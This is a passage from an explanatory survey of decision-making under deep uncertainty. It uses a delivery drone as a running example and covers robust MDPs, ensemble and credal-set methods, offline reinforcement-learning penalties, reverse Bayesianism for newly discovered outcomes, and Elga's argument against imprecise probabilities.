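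A weaker version, *s-rectangularity*, keeps the states separate but lets the actions within a state depend on each other. In one of Grand-Clément's examples of why this can help, one action leads from the starting state to a good state with probability *p*, and the other does so with probability 1 − *p*. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always takes the same action may never reach the good state, but one that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches it half the time, whatever *p* is. If the uncertainty set treated the two actions separately, both could have no chance of reaching the good state, so tossing the coin would seem useless. An s-rectangular set keeps the two probabilities linked, and a Bellman equation still solves the problem.

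Hansen and Sargent found that rectangularity causes more serious problems when the agent fears misspecification. When they started with every model within a given relative entropy of the structured ones and enlarged that set to make it rectangular, it included many implausible models and could leave no meaningful decision to make. They therefore use a rectangular set only for the structured models, where it can represent parameters that change over time, and handle misspecification with a penalty.

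Researchers have made some progress without rectangularity. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs (2026)* describes methods that improve a policy in small steps instead of solving a Bellman equation, some of which find the exact worst case but need considerable computation. But rectangular transition probabilities don't guarantee an easy problem either. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs (2026)* proves that finding a nearly optimal policy becomes NP-hard again if the rewards in different states are uncertain and linked. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes (2026)* proves that the problem is also NP-hard when minimax regret replaces the worst case, even if every state and action has its own uncertainty set. Regret compares the agent's policy with the best policy for the same table, so a row that lowers the agent's return from one state may also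 change what the best policy would have earned from another. A designer who finds the maxmin rule too pessimistic for a long series of decisions therefore can't switch to regret and keep the efficient solution method.

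## The view that disagreement among trained models reveals ignorance

With the methods described so far, someone has to specify the drone's doubt by hand, as the weight of a catch-all, the limits of a credal set or the value of λ. Machine-learning engineers prefer to estimate it from data, usually by training several models on the same records and measuring how much their predictions differ.

Suppose nearly all the drone's recorded flights took place in winds of about 20 kilometres an hour, and 2% of them ended in a crash. In one trained model, the crash probability rises in proportion to wind speed, and in another it rises with the square of wind speed.

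| Wind (km/h) | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 40 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| 60 | 6% | 18% | 12% |

The records settle the answer at 20 km/h but not at 60, so the models disagree more at 60, although nobody told the drone that strong winds were unfamiliar. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the assumption behind the method, that models tend to differ where the data carry too little information and agree where they carry enough. Relying on agreement is riskier, because these two models would also agree about a calm day with ice on the rotors, even though neither takes ice into account.

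### Ways to get several models

Most of this work uses neural networks, programs with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the data. Many settings of the weights fit about equally well, so training from two random starts usually produces different networks.

A *deep ensemble* relies on this. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a recipe that is still the standard comparison:

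1. Build networks that output probabilities, and train them with a proper scoring rule, under which only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
2. Train five of them independently on all the data, each from its own random weights and with the data in a different order.
3. Average their predictions, giving each network equal weight.

An older way to make models differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. This made the predictions worse, probably because each network is then trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks predict flight times of 10 and 20 minutes, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble has a mean of 15 and a variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the disagreement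 between the networks.

A *Bayesian neural network* applies Bayes's rule to all possible settings of the weights and averages their predictions over the posterior. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a network of useful size, so engineers approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights that ordinary training finds. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples possible weights, more often where the posterior is higher, and variational methods search a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, switches off random parts of the network for each prediction and measures how much the predictions vary. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that this is really Bayesian, because a posterior has to depend on the data and engineers often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data. They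 find it more natural to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, and their own ensembles matched or beat it.

They also point out that when every model is wrong, it matters that Bayesian averaging moves towards one model as data accumulate, while an ensemble keeps combining its members. Combining models helps when their errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. If the drone's true crash rate were 4%, a Bayesian drone with the 2% and 6% models would eventually settle on 6%, the closer of the two by the measure that Bayes's rule uses. An equal average of the two would give the correct 4%. If the true rate were 15%, however, both models would be too low, and no average of them could exceed 6%.

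*Evidential learning* tries to get the same information from one network. The network outputs a distribution over probability distributions, usually in the form of counts, much like the imaginary flights in Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. Outputs of 2 crashes and 48 arrivals give an average crash probability of 4% with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Outputs of 20 and 480 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The totals are difficult to train because the records show whether each flight crashed, but not how unsure the network should have been. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the resulting confidence limits differ substantially from how much predictions would vary if someone collected the training data again. In a benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues,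 2026), deep ensembles were clearly better than a single ordinary network at recognising unfamiliar images, and evidential networks were among the worst methods.

### Measuring disagreement in bits

An ensemble can be uncertain because its members disagree or because each member is uncertain, and the average prediction hides which it is. The usual way to separate the two is with *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The entropy of a distribution *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits, so a fair coin has one bit and a certain outcome has none. The disagreement is

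(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions).

The table applies this to pairs of models that predict whether a flight will crash.

| Crash predictions | Average | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty within models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30% and 70% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
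| 2% and 15% | 8.5% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The first two pairs have the same average and the same total uncertainty, one bit, but the models disagree only in the first pair. The amount of disagreement also equals how much the drone would learn, on average, from the outcome about which model is right. After one flight, a drone with the first pair would usually have a good idea of which model is right, while a drone with the second would have learned nothing about it.

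Researchers commonly call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty and the remainder aleatoric, although the remainder also includes any ignorance that all the members share. The measure also leaves out the consequences of being wrong. In the third pair, the drone should wait under both models, so their disagreement doesn't affect its decision. In the last pair, the disagreement is only a third as large, but the drone should fly under one model and wait under the other.

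### From ensembles to credal sets

Averaging the outputs of an ensemble reduces them to a single distribution. The outputs can instead be used to build a credal set. One construction includes every weighted average of the members' predictions. Another, the *box*, includes every distribution that gives each outcome a probability between the lowest and highest that any member gives it. Suppose two networks predict the following for a delivery.

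| | On time | Late | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Second network | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Box | 60–80% | 15–20% | 5–20% |

The box contains a distribution of 65%, 15% and 20%, which no weighted average of the two networks can produce. With only two outcomes, the box and the weighted averages give the same set. Wang and colleagues use the box because it is faster to compute with and was slightly better in their tests at picking out unfamiliar images.

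They measure the uncertainty of a credal set by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of the distributions in it. For predictions of 10% and 90%, this gives 0.53 bits, the same as before. For 2% and 15%, it gives 0.47 bits, more than ten times the previous figure. The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of networks.

They mainly object that the members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starts, so the disagreement mostly reflects the accidents of training. Their method, CreDRO, trains each member for a different assumed distribution shift. It borrows the worst-case idea behind the maxmin rule. Each member trains on the weighting of the examples that makes it do as badly as possible, with no example getting more than 1/δ times its normal weight. This puts all the weight on the hardest fraction δ of the examples. With five members, δ runs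 from 0.5 to 1 in equal steps, so the first member learns from the hardest half of each batch, the second from the hardest 62.5%, and the last from everything. Hard examples are relevant to distribution shift because they often come from groups that are rare in the training data but may be common later.

To test CreDRO, Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks on photographs of ten kinds of object and then mixed in images from other sources. The score is how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. On images of house numbers, CreDRO scored 97.4% and a deep ensemble scored 94.8%. Across five sets of unfamiliar images, CreDRO beat the deep ensemble by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Part of the gain comes from converting the outputs to a credal set. On photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, the deep ensemble scored 90.6%, an ordinary ensemble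 converted to a credal set scored 91.6%, and CreDRO scored 92.5%.

CreDRO also did best on tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the training data. As it rejected more of the images it was most uncertain about, its accuracy on the rest rose, while an earlier credal method's accuracy fell. The hardest examples may be mislabelled, but when Wang and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the training labels, CreDRO still did better than the methods trained without the opponent, though all the methods got worse. A more basic limit is that the opponent can only reweight examples already collected. Reweighting its log can prepare the drone for a windier season, but can't add an ice storm that was never recorded.

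Training many networks is also expensive, and nobody outside the company that built a large model may be able to retrain it at all. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, get a credal set from one finished model. They ask how far its probabilities can move before they fit the training data unacceptably worse. The user chooses a fraction α, and the method does the following for each outcome:

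1. It raises the score that the model gives that outcome, by the same amount for every training example, until the likelihood of the training data falls to α times its original value.
2. It finds the largest acceptable reduction in the same way.
3. It applies both shifts to the model's prediction for a new case, which gives the upper and lower probabilities.

Suppose a drone's model gives a crash probability of 6%, and 6 of its 100 recorded flights crashed. With α = 0.8, the range is about 4.5% to 7.7%, and a drone using the maxmin rule would fly. With α = 0.5, the range is about 3.6% to 9.2%. The top of that range is just above the drone's threshold of 9.1%, so it would wait. The data determine how well each crash probability fits, but someone still has to choose α, which sets how wide the range is.

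Decalibration was slightly worse than the ensemble methods at picking out unfamiliar images, but it needed only the original trained model, while some of the others needed ten. It also works on models that the other methods could not handle, such as CLIP, which matches images to text. Given a photograph of a ship in a dry dock, CLIP's best guess was wrong, but the method gave wide ranges to every class and higher ones to ship, truck and automobile. However, the two shifts are the same for every new case, so the width of the range depends only on the model's own prediction. If the drone's model gives 2%, the range for α = 0.5 is about 1.2% to 3.1%, whether the drone is on its usual route or in a gale that the model badly misjudges, whereas the models in an ensemble might disagree about the gale.

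Labelling can discard evidence of ignorance before training begins. Suppose seven of ten inspectors call a landing site safe and three call it unsafe. If the engineers record only the majority verdict, every network learns that the site is safe, and retraining cannot recover the dispute. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, would instead record that "safe" has a probability of at least 70%. This replaces the single label with a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions. Their network has two outputs, one trained against the least favourable distribution in the set and the other against the most favourable, and the gap between the outputs measures the uncertainty. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, has a network assign belief to groups of answers, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it among the members, which also defines a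 credal set.

### Planning around disagreement

Disagreement matters most to an agent that plans with a learned model. A planner looks for the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. The problem is worst in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns how to act from a fixed log of past actions and their results and can't try anything out. A new plan may lead to situations the log doesn't cover, and the agent can't discover its mistake before it acts.

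Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) introduced MOReL, a method that blocks such plans. It learns a model from the log and divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. It then alters the model so that every unknown pair leads to HALT, an extra state that carries a large penalty and that the agent can never leave. Any standard planner can then look for the best plan in the altered model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in practice, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of an ensemble differ by more than a chosen threshold.

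Kidambi and colleagues proved that a plan's true value is at least its value in the altered model, minus some error terms. One of these depends on α, here the largest error in the predicted probability of any event in the known region. If rewards are at most *R* per step and the discount factor is γ, that term is

2γ*R*α / (1 − γ)².

With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, a plan can earn at most 10 in total, and the term is 180α. The term stays below 1 only if the probabilities in the known region are accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The proof also assumes a detector that labels a pair known only if it can guarantee that accuracy, which agreement among networks does not. Even so, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 standard tests, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

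*MOPO* (2020), from the same month, uses a gentler penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its general form as

penalised reward = *r* − λ*u*,

where *u* is the uncertainty about the result of the action. A larger λ means more caution, the reverse of its effect in the multiplier rule. At a wind speed of 40 km/h, flying is worth 5.6 points under the drone's first model and 1.2 under its second. The average is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 2.2. If the drone uses that standard deviation as *u*, it flies with λ = 1 and waits with λ = 2. With λ = 2 it waits although both models favour flying, just as an agent that fears misspecification may do. If both models had given a crash probability of 6%, the average would again be 3.4 but the penalty would be zero, and the drone would fly.

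Penalties of this kind are still in use. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns several policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, instead of settling on one level of caution, and chooses among them in each state once the agent can interact with its environment. Researchers agree less about what the penalty should measure. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that they have interpreted it as aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or both.

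*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a system that uses camera images and a learned model to predict what each of a robot's proposed actions will lead to. If the predicted outcome is dangerous, UNISafe replaces the action with a safer one. An earlier version guarded only against failures that the model could predict. In a simple driving simulation, the model had no data on cars entering a certain forbidden area, and when a car drove in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. UNISafe therefore also treats an action as a failure when the ensemble disagrees about its result. It scores the action together with the current state, because a falsely predicted result such as the jump can look ordinary.

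A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Foreseen failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Foreseen failures and total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Foreseen failures and disagreement alone (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

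The filter based on total variance had the fewest failures, but it also blocked actions whose results were merely noisy, and the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. Subtracting the noise that each member predicts, much as in the entropy calculation, reversed most of that drop in success. On a real robot arm, UNISafe also reduced failures when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had each brought down a Jenga tower.

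UNISafe sets its threshold so that only a small, chosen share of recordings from ordinary operation would trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many dangers the filter will catch, because the recordings contain no examples of them. In the driving simulation, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states from 94% to 71%.

Disagreement can also fail to rise when the world changes. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found that a slippery floor more than doubled a model's errors while disagreement fell by a quarter. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the robot's caution to its recently observed prediction errors, so the robot must make some errors before its caution can adjust.

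### Learning how to treat the unfamiliar

In MOReL and UNISafe, the designers decided that disagreement is bad. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, instead let the agent learn from experience how to respond to disagreement. They start from *meta-learning*, in which an agent with a memory practises on many related tasks until it can adapt quickly to a new one. Earlier work had found that this training produces agents that behave like ideal Bayesians, but Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted agents that are sensitive to ambiguity.

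Their main experiment resembles Ellsberg's. An agent chooses between two urns of ten marbles, draws one marble, and earns 1 for green, −1 for red and 0 for white. One urn holds marbles of a single colour, and the other holds a mixture. Training has two stages.

1. Twenty agents learn the game separately, with green, red and white marbles only.
2. A further agent learns to choose using the average and standard deviation of the values that the twenty give each urn. Its training adds blue marbles, which the twenty have never met, and each version of the experiment gives blue a fixed reward between −1 and 2.

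The second-stage agent does not see the marbles, so it can only learn whether choices on which the twenty models disagree tend to turn out well or badly, not that blue is bad.

The test introduced yellow marbles, which no agent had encountered. The twenty disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. Agents that had lost points on blue avoided urns with many yellow marbles, and those that had gained from blue preferred them. The same happened in a small simulated room where agents walked around collecting marbles. Both kinds of agent still picked up the green marbles and avoided the red ones, although the cautious kind missed slightly more of the green.

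Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem describes an agent whose dislike of ambiguity is a fixed part of its preferences. Here the agent learns to dislike or like ambiguity from its history, so whoever chooses the surprises used in training also determines how cautious it will be. A run of pleasant surprises could make the agent reckless, even though nothing about blue marbles is evidence about yellow ones.

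Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that real ambiguity may arise when an agent's hypotheses leave out some mechanism in the world. Their experiment tests a milder case. The twenty agents had never been shown a yellow marble, but their input had a place for yellow from the start. Their disagreement could register yellow for that reason, and a hazard that does not change the input cannot make the networks disagree.

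## The view that no list of models can be complete

Suppose a town has moved its landing pad and built a playground on the old site, but nobody has updated the drone's map. If the drone flies there, it may land among children, which its operators would count as a loss of 1,000 points. Its weather models give this outcome a probability of zero because they allow only "arrives" and "crashes". *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning largely overlooks hazards like this one, which nobody thought to include.

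The strongest argument for this view is that distributions, credal sets and ensembles all start from possibilities someone has listed. Bayes's rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A credal set over the drone's two outcomes can include every crash probability from 0 to 100% and still leave out the playground. Networks in an ensemble can't disagree about a third outcome if they can only output "arrives" or "crashes".

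### The limit of the protective belt

The multiplier rule also guards against distributions that nobody has proposed, but not against those that give probability to an outcome the drone's model rules out. Its penalty, relative entropy, is the average of log(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the drone's model and *p* is the alternative distribution. If *p* gives the playground any probability and *q* gives it zero, the calculation divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. The search for the worst case therefore never selects *p*, however terrible the outcome.

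The rule's closed form has the same gap, because it averages exp(−*u*/λ) only over the outcomes the model includes. With λ = 50, exp(−*u*/λ) for landing on the playground is exp(1000/50), or about 485 million, but the 2% model leaves that outcome out, so it is multiplied by a probability of zero. The value of flying under that model is therefore still 2.6 points. Giving the playground one chance in a billion would be enough to lower it to about −18.

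The protective belt that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues put around a list of models does slightly better. Because only the nearest model counts, the agent can take an outcome into account if even one model allows it. If every model excludes the outcome, the penalty is again infinite. This follows from their axiom that the agent must be indifferent between two actions if every model on the list assigns probability 1 to their turning out the same. Suppose the drone could carry a camera that checks whether the pad is where the map puts it. Under both weather models, the camera makes no difference to the result, so the drone would leave it behind to save a hundredth of a point.

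Dropping that axiom lets in distances with finite penalties. *Total variation*, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so it can never exceed 1. Suppose the drone guards against every distribution within one percentage point of its 2% model by this measure. The worst of them moves that point from arriving to the playground, which makes flying worth

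0.97 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −2.3,

and the drone waits. *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, also stays finite, provided someone has said how far apart the outcomes are.

Both distances can still be calculated only if the playground is on the list, because otherwise the sum would not include the −1,000. The drone could instead list outcomes by score rather than by cause, so that the list includes "loses 1,000 points" whatever the cause. Such a list could be complete, but the drone could not use it to work out how likely a large loss is, or that a camera would make one less likely.

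### When a new outcome turns up

Once the operators find out about the playground, the drone needs new probabilities. Bayes's rule removes possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest, but it never adds one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives a rule for revising probabilities when a possibility is added. One of its examples is Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

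In their theory, a state specifies the outcome that each available action would have. If the drone can take a coastal or an inland route, and each may end in an arrival or a crash, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3 × 3 = 9, including the original four. Discovering a third route instead raises it to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each original state splits in two.

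Karni and Vierø's main assumption about new outcomes is that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks two actions that differ only in the old states. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility and a fixed attitude to known odds, this implies that the old probabilities keep their ratios. Suppose the drone had assigned 94% to arriving and 6% to crashing. If it now assigns 10% to the playground, the other two shrink to 84.6% and 5.4%. Karni and Vierø apply the same rule when an agent knew of an outcome but thought that its action couldn't cause it. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

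The rule does not determine the 10%. Karni and Vierø reply, correctly, that Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's prior either, but here the drone's best choice depends on this number. Flying was worth 3.4 points before the discovery. With the playground included, the trip is worthwhile only if the probability of landing there is below about 0.34%.

Keeping the old ratios is not always right either, because a new idea can change how the old possibilities relate to one another. For this reason, Steele and Stefánsson deny in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality always requires the rule, though they find it intuitive in simple cases. Someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French has no obvious reason to change that ratio on realising that it could be a drama. But suppose the drone's designers think ice and motor faults are equally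 likely causes of a crash, and then realise that salt spray can corrode a motor. On a coastal route, a motor fault should now seem the more likely cause.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, addresses counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by proposing that the agent first revises its set of possibilities and only then extends its beliefs to the new ones. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, allow an agent's entire view to change when it becomes aware of something. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the agent had thought possible. This is necessary in the case of the moved pad, because the drone can no longer arrive safely at the old site. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its prior. Even if the agent updates every candidate prior by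 the reverse Bayesian rule, becoming aware of a new event may lead it to switch to a different prior.

### Expecting to be surprised

An agent in Karni and Vierø's first theory assumes at every stage that its list is complete, however often it has been wrong before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) corrects this by adding an outcome called "none of the above". It stands for unlisted outcomes, whereas the catch-all hypothesis stood for unlisted models. With two routes and two named outcomes, there are again nine states, but the agent can fully describe only four of them.

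The agent assigns a probability and a utility to the unnamed outcome. The utility is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites it. A fearful agent acts boldly where it expects no surprises and prudently elsewhere. Discoveries can increase or decrease the agent's sense of how much it doesn't know. Mapping a region left explorers with less of the Earth to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA made biologists more aware of how much they did not know.

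All of this takes place within a single probability distribution, so a Bayesian can fairly say that unawareness doesn't defeat the approach. But there is little evidence to base the numbers on. If the drone gives "none of the above" a probability of 1%, it should fly as long as it values that outcome above about −337 points, and it is hard to see what evidence could show whether an unimaginable event would be better or worse than that. Karni and Vierø also describe work by the economist Asen Kochov, in which an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete has a set of priors instead of one. That avoids choosing a single number, but someone still has to decide how wide the set should be.

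Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful. They hold that people can learn when to expect surprises, and they argue that a modest extension of Bayesian theory can capture the effects of expecting them. They apply the idea to solar radiation management, a proposed way to limit climate change. Even its supporters admit they can't predict its consequences on a global scale.

A drone operator could do something similar by recording how often trips on new and familiar routes end in a way that nobody had listed. These records would give some idea of how often surprises happen, but they would be much weaker evidence about how bad the next one could be. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies a comparable agent, which samples objects one after another and may meet a kind it has never seen. When it does, the relative probabilities of the kinds it already knew stay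 the same.

### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Lehman and colleagues want agents that can succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, mostly leaves such situations out. Researchers usually assume that the agent will work in the environment it trained in. A robust Markov decision process relaxes this assumption with an uncertainty set, but someone has to specify in numbers how the environment might vary. Such a specification would not cover a different kind of change, such as a playground where the landing pad used to be.

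Other assumptions concern time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points a thousand steps from now counts for about 0.04 points today, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. Designers also tend to divide training into separate episodes. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly sooner may then score better in every episode, because the next one starts with fresh motors. After training, a company may install the same policy in hundreds of machines, and rare weather could make them all fail on the same day.

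Lehman and colleagues do not think that meta-learning solves the problem. An agent that practises on a fixed family of tasks does best by identifying which one it faces and applying a solution it has already learned. Training does not reward it for being able to handle tasks outside the family. Detecting novelty isn't enough either, because the agent must also know how to respond. The sensible response to a strange mushroom that combines features of several edible ones is to leave it alone, but a drone in mid-air has no equally simple way to abstain.

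Biological evolution relies on none of these assumptions. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships and spread rapidly, although their ancestors had never lived there. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to four features of evolution: life keeps branching into different forms, each new form changes the conditions that other species face, lineages that can't cope die out, and mutation can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. Because lineages differ, some may survive changes that nothing in the process predicted.

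Lehman and colleagues call evolution's strategy *diversify-and-filter*. The usual strategy in machine learning is *anticipate-and-train*, in which people collect the situations they can think of, train one policy on them, and hope it generalises. A drone company could borrow from evolution by training many landing systems that all work on ordinary days but in different ways, then discarding those that fail unusual tests. Lehman and colleagues suggest a scheme of this sort and propose that language models could invent the tests, but they accept that training on invented scenarios still relies on anticipating situations.

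Another of their suggestions, which depends less on anyone's imagination, is to train competing language models on text in the order people wrote it and keep the models that best handle what came next. For example, a model trained only on text written before 2019 would have to handle the arrival of COVID-19. The surprises would be real, but there is only one historical sequence of them.

### Games whose rules change

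Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose testing agents on games whose rules can change abruptly at any point. The changes may affect how the game responds to a move, what earns a reward, and which actions and observations are available. For instance, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. The player does not know which game it is playing or which games are possible.

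Their suggested benchmark has a near test, with variants of a familiar game, and a far test, with different games altogether.

| Training game | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Shuffled starting positions, other boards or new pieces | Poker and backgammon |
| Texas hold'em poker | Omaha and five-card draw | Chess or Go |
| Mario | New levels and fan-made versions | Pac-Man |

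Samothrakis and colleagues propose showing the agent perhaps five to ten demonstrations of the new game. The agent would get no model of the rules, so it could not search ahead for good moves. They did not run trained agents on this test. One weakness is that developers would soon train their agents on any published list of test games. An agent that has practised poker after chess faces a task its developers anticipated, so the organisers would have to keep inventing games after the agents were finished.

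### Extinction and broad training

Evolution's record looks better than it is because people mostly see the survivors. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years, but that long success did not prepare them for predators such as early jawed fish, which drove them into decline before they died out. Lehman and colleagues expect life on Earth to survive even a full-scale nuclear war, but the process as a whole can be that robust even if almost any particular species is lost.

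A single drone is in the same position as the organism, and its operators can't rely on accidents to sort good landing systems from bad ones. They would learn about the playground only after a child was hurt. A hazard that destroyed every variant at once would also leave nothing to select from. Testing the variants in a simulator avoids the casualties, but the simulator's programmers then have to think of including the playground.

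Another reply is that the latest models learn from much more than a short list. Steele and Stefánsson count as unawareness both ideas that an agent cannot understand and familiar possibilities that it fails to consider at the time. The moved pad is an example of the second kind. A drone guided by a model trained on a large part of the internet would have learned about playgrounds, children and out-of-date maps, and might recognise the danger on sight even though nobody had listed it as an outcome of landing.

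Lehman and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that broad data and large networks produce a wide range of adaptive behaviour, which may be adequate for many everyday situations, but they have doubts about new kinds of task. Some of their evidence was already becoming outdated when they published it in January 2025. They cite the ARC puzzles, which test skills that training data hardly covers, but note that these had defeated language models only "until recently". Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, which disagreement failed to reveal, better supports a narrower claim, that an agent can fail to notice a change it was not prepared for.

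Much therefore depends on how often surprises are new combinations of familiar things. Iceland's hydropower planners overlooked climate change, although scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate. An adviser who had read everything in print could have warned the planners. But if Karni and Vierø are right that syphilis was new to Europeans, reading could not have warned them about it before Columbus sailed.

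## Can an agent with many probabilities choose consistently?

Critics of credal sets argue that even an agent that has listed every possible outcome may choose badly, because decisions that each seem acceptable under a set of probabilities can add up to a result that nobody would want. A Bayesian agent with a single distribution avoids this, and some critics conclude that only such an agent is rational.

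### Elga's two bets

Elga argues for this conclusion with two bets on an event H, such as rain tomorrow. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Its probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%.

| | If H | If not H | Expected value if H has probability *p* | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose 10 | win 15 | 15 − 25*p* | −5 |
| Bet B | win 15 | lose 10 | 25*p* − 10 | −7.5 |
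| Both bets | gain 5 | gain 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent decides whether to take bet A and is then immediately offered bet B. It knows from the start that both offers are coming and learns nothing about H in between. Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 60%, and bet B if *p* is above 40%, so a Bayesian always takes at least one. For the agent with the range, some probabilities in its set favour each bet and others count against it. Under the permissive rules of Levi and Walley, it may refuse both bets and end with nothing, although taking both would have earned 5 for certain.

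Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all.

- The agent could evaluate bets at the midpoint of its range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to it. If the evidence is too vague to justify a precise probability, it is odd that it should justify a precise price.
- Refusing A could narrow the agent's range to 60–80%, so that it then accepts B. But by the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho should become more confident that it will rain, although the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
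- The agent could plan to take B whenever it refuses A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, she must take B, but if nobody had ever offered her A, she could refuse B. The consequences of taking B are the same in both cases, so Elga sees no reason for her to treat them differently.

The argument depends on the premise that a rational agent never refuses both bets. Elga doesn't argue further for this premise, but asks the reader to picture such an agent and agree. Levi had considered a similar case and accepted the refusals. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the premise doesn't follow from the usual ban on choosing an option that is worse than another whatever happens. That ban applies to options available at the same time, and this agent never gets to choose between taking both bets and taking neither.

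Chandler also proves that a maxmin agent that thinks ahead will take at least one of the bets. With the range of 10–80%, it reasons as follows.

1. If it refuses A, bet B alone could be worth as little as −7.5, so it will refuse B as well and end with 0.
2. If it accepts A, adding B guarantees 5, while keeping A alone could be worth as little as −5, so it will accept B.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so it accepts A.

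The proof assumes that the agent expects to remember its first choice, keep the same range and continue following the rule. A maxmin agent that considers each bet in isolation would refuse both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that the maxmin rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

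Chandler shows that even an agent that thinks ahead can refuse both bets under the permissive rules E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance. These rules let the agent go either way on B, so it can't firmly predict what it will do. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, defend permissive rules in a related problem by distinguishing what a rule permits from what it requires. The same defence is available here, since E-admissibility and maximality also permit the agent to take both bets. This defence may work in theory, but a program that follows one of these rules and declines any bet the rule doesn't require will refuse both bets every time.

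### When evidence widens a range

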